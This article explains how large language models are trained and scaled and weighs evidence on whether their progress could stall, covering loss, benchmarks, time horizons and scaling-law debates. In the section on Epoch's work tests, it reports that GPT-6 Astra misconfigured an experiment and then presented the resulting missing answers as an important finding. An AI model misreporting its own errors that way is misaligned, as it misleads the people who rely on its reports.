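# Could progress in large language models stall, and what would AI firms do if it did?

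## How large language models are built and improved

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict text, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and nearly every LLM uses the transformer, a network design from 2017. Since 2022, critics have argued that LLMs would stop improving. Defenders have replied that they would not, or that a stall would hardly matter because something else would take over. To judge these claims, it helps to know what is supposed to improve and how developers improve it.

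### Tokens, prediction and attention

Before an LLM processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models built by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. These models are a useful example because the team released the training data, logs and code along with them, which the leading American firms do not do. The largest model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has 64,256, so its tokenizer cuts the same text into more pieces.

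Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is finished.

The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. Training starts from random weights. The network predicts a token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the real token would have received more probability. Developers don't write in any grammar or facts. Because the right answer is always the next token, nobody has to label the text, so developers can use trillions of tokens.

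The transformer's main ingredient is attention, a way of drawing on context. Take the sentence "The soup was too hot, so Anna let it cool." To make good predictions after "it", the network needs to connect that word with "soup". In an attention layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the keys of "it" and every earlier token, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. If training has gone well, "soup" gets a large weight. In the notation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the whole operation is

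$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of each query and key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. A transformer does several of these comparisons side by side, passes the result through an ordinary small network, and repeats the whole thing layer after layer. The largest K2 model has 61 layers.

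Vaswani's team at Google was working on translation when it developed the transformer, and speed was a large part of the design's appeal. The recurrent networks popular at the time processed a sentence one position after another, whereas a transformer can process all positions at once during training. The team's larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems. The drawback is that an attention layer compares every token with every other, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. Whether this or anything else about the design limits progress is disputed.

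### Loss and perplexity

Developers score a model's predictions with a number called the loss. For each token in a test text, they look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens scored, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an illustration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has the first word and predicts the other three:

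| Correct next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.303. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{2.303}$, or 10. So this model did as well overall as one that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten. People sometimes say that such a model is choosing among ten options, but Sebastian Raschka cautions in a separate explainer that this is only an intuition. The table shows why, because "like" was easy to guess and "chocolate" was hard.

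Lower is better on both measures. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that gave every token in the large K2 vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 250,624 and a loss of about 12.4. Taking 0.1 off the loss always cuts perplexity by about a tenth, so small changes in loss are bigger than they look. "Log-perplexity", the term on OpenAI's published chart, is another name for the loss.

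This number also measures compression. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and "chocolate", at one in fifty, takes between five and six, so better prediction means a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats prediction and compression as equivalent. He says most of the other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

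The loss is easy to misuse, though. The test text must be new to the model, or the model could score well by memorising it. Models with different tokenizers predict different pieces of text, so their losses per token are generally not comparable. A low loss on news articles does not guarantee a low loss on source code, and the loss does not directly measure whether an answer is true or an argument valid. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, stresses that the loss describes only the first stage of training. What happens after that stage can change a model a great deal.

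### From base model to product

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes LLM training as two phases that "share almost nothing beyond the weights". In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature in many languages. This used most of the project's computing power. The team ran small experiments beforehand to settle the main choices, including which kinds of text to use and in what proportions. It then trained the model with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in longer and longer passages. Some developers call this stage mid-training.

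The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use because it just continues text. If a user types a question, it may well continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls base models generally unsuited to practical applications. Post-training is everything developers do to make them suitable.

Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Methods differ in where the scores come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they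 prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. The software company JetBrains used RLVR for its Mellum 2 models. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every training task had an unambiguous automatic check, so the training didn't need a reward model, whose errors might overwhelm the signal.

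The order of these steps varies. JetBrains fine-tuned first and finished with reinforcement learning. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model, each for a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into a single model and fine-tuned that model on demonstrations. All of this took about 13 days.

RLVR also changed how models answer questions. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so the model can build on a partial result or drop a bad one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about something dark that is ground up and then drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model considered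 a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering coffee. Each extra token of reasoning increases inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, then publicly described how to train such a model using hard questions, a reliable automatic checker and enough computing power, without large-scale human annotation. During training, the model developed habits such as checking its own work.

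The public uses models through larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, puts a chat window, web access and content filters around one or more models, such as GPT-5. Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, depend heavily on this surrounding software, often called a harness or scaffolding. Several products can also share one base model. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project pieced together a family tree in which most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another. A new product name is therefore weak evidence of a new pretraining run.

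### Four ways to improve a model

The most obvious way to improve a model is to use more computing power in training, by making the model larger, training it on more text, or both. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and the largest runs had probably passed $10^{26}$ by 2025. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year. Fitted formulas called scaling laws describe how much a model's loss falls as training compute increases.

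Developers can also improve a model by training it on more or better data. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. About 10 trillion tokens of K2's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning software generated them.

Developers also improve models with better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. According to a 2024 estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If that continues and the compute developers pay for keeps growing fivefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to 10 to 30 times more compute annually. GPT-5 illustrates the gains from algorithms, because OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests. On a smaller scale, one of the K2 Team's models nearly matches another trained on the same data while using about a seventh as many parameters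 for each token.

The last option is to keep the same base model and spend more on post-training or inference. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Not all of that gap is due to reasoning, since base models were changing too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to separate the two effects using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, as measured by perplexity, scores on the same index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading firms' closed models, but it suggests that a good part of recent progress did not need better pretraining.

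### Architecture, objective and product

The transformer is an architecture, a way of connecting the parts of a neural network. Next-token prediction is an objective, the task a model is trained to do during pretraining. An LLM such as the one behind ChatGPT is a product of both, plus a lot of post-training. Arguments about whether "LLMs" or "transformers" have reached their limits often confuse these three things.

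Transformers and next-token prediction can be separated quite easily. Transformers have brought large gains in image and speech recognition, and most leading general-purpose AI models now use them, a category that Bengio and colleagues say includes image generators and robot controllers. Many of these systems do not chat. A network can also predict the next token without standard transformer layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 102 designs, including xLSTM 7B, a modern recurrent network, and hybrids such as Kimi Linear and LFM2.5, which replace most of their standard attention layers with operations that need less computation. Next-token prediction might therefore survive on another architecture if transformers turned out to have a fatal flaw, and transformers might still work well with a different objective if next-token prediction stopped producing gains.

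### Why the question matters

Many investments and plans depend on models continuing to improve. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much as those of 2025, and many forecasts of very advanced AI assume something similar. Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. Bengio and colleagues call investments on this scale a bet on uncertain returns and warn that firms may cut back sharply if the revenue does not come, which would slow progress. Their report also presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and treats all four as plausible. The scenarios range from AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive work to progress stalling, much as the speed of passenger aircraft rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500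 knots.

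## What would count as a stall

A stall is a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in progress, but whether one has happened depends on the measure. After 1960, for example, passenger aircraft stopped getting faster but kept getting safer and cheaper to fly. People who predict a stall in LLMs may mean any of four things.

| What stalls | How it would show | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | New base models predict unseen text no better than old ones | Capability, through post-training and longer reasoning |
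| Capability | New models can't do tasks that defeated the old ones | Loss, if models only get better at predicting details that no task needs |
| An input | Developers can't get more text, chips or electricity | Capability, if better algorithms stretch what they have |
| Economic return | The next improvement costs more than it earns | Loss and capability, while somebody is still willing to pay |

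These affect one another. A firm that lost most of its revenue would buy fewer chips, for instance, and its models would improve more slowly. But over a few years, one can stall completely while another keeps improving. Ivanov's comparison of open-weight reasoning models is an example. Among models whose base models were equally good at prediction, loss alone would have suggested a stall, but scores on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

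Loss could also keep falling while useful abilities stall. A model that learned more street addresses and footballers' birthdays would have a lower loss on web text without writing better programs. Progress could also stall for economic reasons, even if each new model was clearly better than the last. If each one cost five times as much as the one before and brought in only twice the revenue, investors would eventually stop funding them.

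### No method, or no fuel

Some sceptics expect LLMs to keep improving for as long as the inputs keep growing, and expect the inputs to run short around the end of the decade. This is a different claim from saying that the method has stopped working, although both would look the same on a chart of capability against time. Let $C$ be capability and $E$ be effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

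$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{dC}{d\ln E} \times \frac{d\ln E}{dt}$$

The first factor is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in effective compute. If it falls to zero, the method has stopped working and more chips won't help. The second factor is how fast effective compute grows. If that falls to zero, progress stops, but the method still works as well as before, so progress would resume with the next big data centre.

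A shortage of chips alone would probably slow progress sharply rather than halt it. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept getting two to six times more efficient each year, effective compute would grow at 30% to 53% of its previous pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown would be sharper if researchers need ever more compute to discover better algorithms, as they may well.

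Plotting capability against both effective compute and the date can show which kind of stall is happening. If the line flattens on both charts, the method is failing. If it flattens only against the date, developers have run short of effective compute.

### When a benchmark stops rising

A benchmark score can also stop rising because models already answer almost every question correctly. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, along with 99.9% on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes both results as close to the maximum. However good the next model is, it can add at most 2.4 points on Tier 4.

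The same thing happened more slowly to MMLU, a test of general knowledge that developers used to quote for every new model. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest meaningful score is about 93%. The best score on the ECI rose by 21 points from 2023 to 2025. Judged by MMLU alone, though, progress seems to collapse over those two years, with a gain of 4 points compared with 42 in the previous three.

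### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI avoids the ceiling by combining easy and hard benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that the group built on a matching scale. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

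$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Nobody sets these values by hand. An algorithm searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Take two invented questions with a discrimination of 1, an easy one of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 4:

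| Model's ability | Chance on the easy question | Chance on the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The models improve by equal steps, but progress seems to slow down if we look only at the easy question, where the gain is 38 points and then 10, and to speed up if we look only at the hard one. A fit that uses both questions can recover the equal steps.

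The index only works while some benchmarks remain hard, because a model that answers everything correctly could have any ability above a certain level. The units are also arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 14 points in a year is seven-tenths of the gap between those two models, and the index doesn't measure how much that gap matters to a user.

A single score also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee splits the index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 overall and 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Progress in one field could stall for quite a while before the overall score showed it.

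### The speed-up since 2024

Progress on the ECI has sped up rather than stalled. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tested whether one straight line or two fit their scores better. Two lines fit better, with the break on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, roughly 1.9 times as fast. With only 17 models, the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. The 90% interval for its size runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

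METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, paid programmers to do a range of tasks and timed them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. Timothy B. Lee puts the time horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Epoch AI found that this trend became 40% steeper on a logarithmic scale in October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models came out.

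METR's time-horizon measure also becomes less reliable for the most capable models. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR has urged people to take the noise in these estimates seriously. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that the model was slightly above trend at a 50% success rate but on trend or slightly below it at 80%. A saturated exam makes progress look as if it has stopped, whereas a saturated time-horizon test gives less precise estimates, which could hide a slowdown as easily as an acceleration.

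In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to early data and scoring it on later data. The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated. Two separate lines fitted each of them best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. A single line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. However, only about a year of its results predates reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The results are therefore compatible with a stall in work that is harder to check.

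The period just before the break shows the risk of declaring a stall too early. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 for March 2023, and the next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, scores 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following ten months the record rose by 16 points. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the flat year may be partly noise, but one flat year is clearly not enough to establish a lasting stall. The trend since then has been quite regular, which helps in judging a stall. The line Epoch fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 projected a score of 165 to 166 for September, and Astra scored 166.

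The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist interprets the recent record as two separate speedups, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, at different times. This matters for identifying a stall because two one-off speedups, seen together, can look like continuing acceleration. Individual firms' scores offer some support for this reading. OpenAI gained under 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 14 in the seven months to o1, its first full reasoning model, and has averaged about 14 a year since. Anthropic gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the fit is loose, because OpenAI's best score also rose by 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, nearly matching Anthropic's pace.

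METR has examined Anthropic's later speed-up using internal evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured the change on the AECI, a benchmark index like Epoch's. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other firms' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

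Any of these trends could end. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because firms are scaling up more expensive methods from a very low starting point. In the equation above, this means that fuel has been growing unusually fast. A slowdown could follow once the new methods take up a large share of the budget, even if they still worked as well as before.

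### Better scores, same rejected work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, with six models and 11 tasks. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Only meeting all the criteria would justify handing a task over, and a manager would have sent back every piece of work.

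Some of the mistakes were basic failures of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to copy.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none of the six met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. So two models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in how much of a real job they get right.

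This is not evidence of a capability stall. A pass mark of 100% creates a floor effect, the opposite of saturation. A model can go from meeting a tenth of the criteria to nine-tenths without passing any more tasks, and its score rises only when it meets every criterion for a task. This has already happened with making a basic chart, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. The test is, however, a reason not to infer economic value directly from the ECI, because work that a person must check and repair may save little time. Capability can therefore rise for years before the economic return on it does.

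### Forecasts of a stall by 2030

The OECD's scenario in which progress stalls by 2030 is a capability stall, because it concerns how AI compares with people at cognitive work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the scenario plausible, a word that covers anything from a small chance to an even one. The report's comparison with aircraft better fits a different kind of stall, in which firms know how to build better models but decline to pay for them. Engineers learned to build faster airliners, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few airlines could make money that way.

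Trend projections are easier to check. Timothy B. Lee calculates that if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every six or seven months, models should manage a 40-hour task in 2027 and a month of work in 2028. If they were still limited to tasks of a day or two in 2030, that would be a capability stall by any reasonable definition, but someone would have to pay for tests long enough to show it. One 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 in programmers' wages.

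Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in an earlier experiment, and the AI failed every task. According to Hong and colleagues, he expects that to change by the end of the decade. If it doesn't, but benchmark scores have kept rising, AI will have fallen short of his forecast for useful work, and a chart of the ECI won't show it.

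## Why scaling brings diminishing returns

Researchers have a fairly good formula for how loss changes with compute, but nobody has a reliable one for capability. Loss falls along a smooth curve that flattens as training runs get bigger. Critics and defenders of LLMs mostly accept this curve but disagree about whether it is bad news.

### The price of halving the loss

Some loss will remain however good a model gets, because writers have choices. Even a perfect predictor couldn't know whether the next word after "For lunch she had" is "soup" or "pasta". Researchers call this part the irreducible loss, $E$. The rest, the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute:

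$$L - E = kC^{-a}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, and $k$ is a constant that depends on the text and the training method. The exponent $a$ sets how quickly the loss falls. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply $C$ by $2^{1/a}$, which is 1,024 if $a$ is 0.1 and about a million if $a$ is 0.05.

Returns diminish because each halving of the reducible loss takes the same multiple of compute but lowers the loss by less than the previous halving. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the reducible loss from 0.4 to 0.2 takes 1,024 times the compute. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 takes another 1,024-fold increase, for half the reduction.

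### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's correction

The best-known early measurements come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the loss fell along a power law with no sign of levelling off. Their formulas had no irreducible term, so the whole loss fell as $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute spent as efficiently as possible. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models on modest amounts of data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

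Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. If a developer enlarges the model but not the data, the second term shrinks towards zero while the third stays the same, so the extra size soon stops helping. Training compute is about $6ND$, so with fixed compute, a bigger model has to be trained on less text. The team found that it is best to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but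 a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to Kaplan's training schedule, which was the same length for every model. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a better explanation. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the lists of numbers that the network works on and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and found that the best model size grew as $C^{0.49}$ when they counted all the parameters, close to Hoffmann's result, and as $C^{0.74}$ when they left out the embeddings, close to Kaplan's.

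Hoffmann's fitted formula had its own fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the team had done fewer than 500. The corrected fit is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

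For a model that splits its compute in the best way, the two exponents combine into one:

$$a = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.178$$

At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, much less than a million times. The difference matters for the best-known argument that scaling is doomed.

### The argument from small exponents

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi work on computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask how much computing it takes to shrink an error. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, ask the same of LLMs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

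1. The exponents that link loss to compute, data and model size are all about 0.1 or smaller.
2. With exponents that small, a worthwhile improvement costs far too much. Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5, so cutting its error tenfold takes 100 times the computing, and scientists already find that hard to live with. At 0.1 the same improvement takes ten billion times the computing, and at 0.05 it takes $10^{20}$ times.
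3. Science and many professions need far fewer errors than LLMs make.
4. Scaling therefore can't deliver that reliability, and the attempt is unsustainable, even if loss keeps falling.

Coveney and Succi reserve the word "wall" for something more drastic than diminishing returns, where the scaling exponent changes sign and extra resources make the results worse. This can happen in ordinary numerical work, such as when a program estimates a slope from two nearby points. The estimate improves as the points move closer together, until rounding errors take over and it gets worse. Coveney and Succi accept that LLMs have not shown this behavior, and they regard the debate about walls as fairly marginal. They think the cost of scaling would become prohibitive first. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) defend the same conclusion against critics in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling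 Exponents*.

### Which exponent is the right one?

The first premise depends on confusing total loss with reducible loss. The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan's formula, in which total loss can fall to zero. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a total loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Halving the remaining 0.16 or so takes 49 times the compute.

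Succi and colleagues reply that the irreducible part of the loss, which they call the pedestal, makes the diminishing returns worse. They calculate a "running exponent", the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% increase in resources. For Chinchilla, it is about 0.014. As a model grows, the pedestal makes up more of its loss, and the running exponent drops. The calculation is correct, but a low running exponent can be a sign of success. A model that had learned nearly everything there is to learn from text would have a running exponent close to zero because it had almost no avoidable error left.

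Kaplan and colleagues had already illustrated this problem with a thought experiment in which someone appends random tokens to every test passage. The random tokens raise the loss by a fixed amount that no model can remove, so every percentage improvement looks smaller, although the models are exactly as good as before. They concluded that distance from the lowest achievable loss would be the more meaningful measure.

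Succi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents, taken from earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan. The argument assumes that the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions, and that a model approximates a smooth function by dividing the surface into $N$ small cells. The width of each cell shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, and with a straight-line approximation in each cell the squared error shrinks as the fourth power of the width, so the exponent is $4/d$. If $d$ is around 100 for language, the exponent is 0.04. They infer that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce $4/d$ as a lower bound, so the exponent could be higher. The corrected Chinchilla fit has an exponent of 0.348 for model size, which would correspond to only 11 or 12 dimensions.

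A more formal derivation, in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025), gives a figure near the measured one. Yang analyses a simplified transformer whose reducible error falls exponentially at first and then as $C^{-1/7}$, where $C$ is compute. Halving the error in this second phase takes 128 times the compute. The analysis assumes "lazy" training, in which the network hardly changes its internal features, and Yang expects models that learn new features to improve on this rate.

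So the first premise holds in a weaker form. An exponent of 0.178 is still low by the standards of simulation, and a tenfold cut in reducible loss would take about 400,000 times the compute. The amount of reducible loss left is less certain. Chinchilla's is 0.23 under Hoffmann's original fit and 0.16 under the corrected one, a large difference for two fits to overlapping data.

### What a halving costs in years

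A multiple of compute means little without knowing how fast compute grows. At recent rates, fivefold a year for training compute and 10 to 30 times for effective compute, a halving takes this long:

| Exponent | Compute needed | Years, chips and spending alone | Years, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | 49 times | 2.4 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 4.3 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 times | 8.6 | 4.1 to 6.0 |

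By these estimates, the industry has been achieving a thousandfold increase in effective compute every two or three years, so the second premise is too strong as a claim about the recent past. It may still be right about the future, because much of the growth comes from spending more each year, and nobody can keep multiplying a budget for long. The benefit of better algorithms is also limited. If a new method makes each operation twice as useful, the curve shifts as though the developer had doubled $C$, but the exponent stays the same, so the next halving needs just as large a multiple and developers would have to keep finding improvements.

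Changing the exponent would help more. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to try this, and some evidence suggests that the choice of data matters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces the exponents to statistical properties of text, and cites work by Sorscher and colleagues in which carefully selecting training examples improved performance faster than a power law. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that making a transformer deeper or wider at the same overall size hardly affected its loss.

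Coveney and Succi's argument concerns one of the kinds of stall described earlier, a shortage of fuel, meaning money, chips or electricity. If any of these ran short, a low exponent would make the slowdown worse. Their argument doesn't show that the method has stopped working.

### Where the curve might end

A power law has no point at which progress stops. With an exponent of 0.178, each doubling of compute removes about 12% of the reducible loss, whether the model is small or large. Forecasting a halt at a particular size therefore requires evidence beyond the power law.

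Kaplan and colleagues found a possible stopping point where two of their own scaling laws contradict each other. They advised increasing training data slowly as compute grew, but their data law limited how low the loss could go with so little text. The two curves crossed at about $10^{24}$ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in language. The largest runs have since passed that point by a factor of about a hundred, and pretraining is still not plateauing, as Raschka put it in the title of an article. Chinchilla largely explains why, since the two laws hardly conflict if data grows as $C^{0.5}$ instead of $C^{0.27}$.

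The curve is a fit to past training runs, so optimists can't treat it as a guarantee either. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula becomes less accurate the further researchers extrapolate from the runs they fitted it to. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and reports that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. Hoffmann's team also noticed a slight bend in their results at larger scales and left it for future work.

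### Do errors pile up?

Coveney and Succi also make the more ambitious claim that the small exponents are a symptom of something in the way neural networks learn, and that the same thing will keep LLMs unreliable. A network has to be nonlinear to learn anything interesting, and a nonlinear network turns bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs into outputs with some other distribution. In many complex systems, such distributions have fat tails, so extreme values occur fairly often and averages take far more data to estimate accurately. In one of their examples, it takes 10,000 times as many samples to match the accuracy of a Gaussian process. They call this the resilience of uncertainty, and fear that it lets errors accumulate until the output is worthless, especially when models train on text from other models.

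The weak step in the argument is from "not Gaussian" to "fat-tailed". The paper acknowledges that a non-Gaussian distribution need not be fat-tailed, and that the result depends on the details of the network. Its worked example uses a function whose output always lies between -1 and 1, so the output has no long tails. The paper adds that the activation functions in practical transformers seem to protect against such tails.

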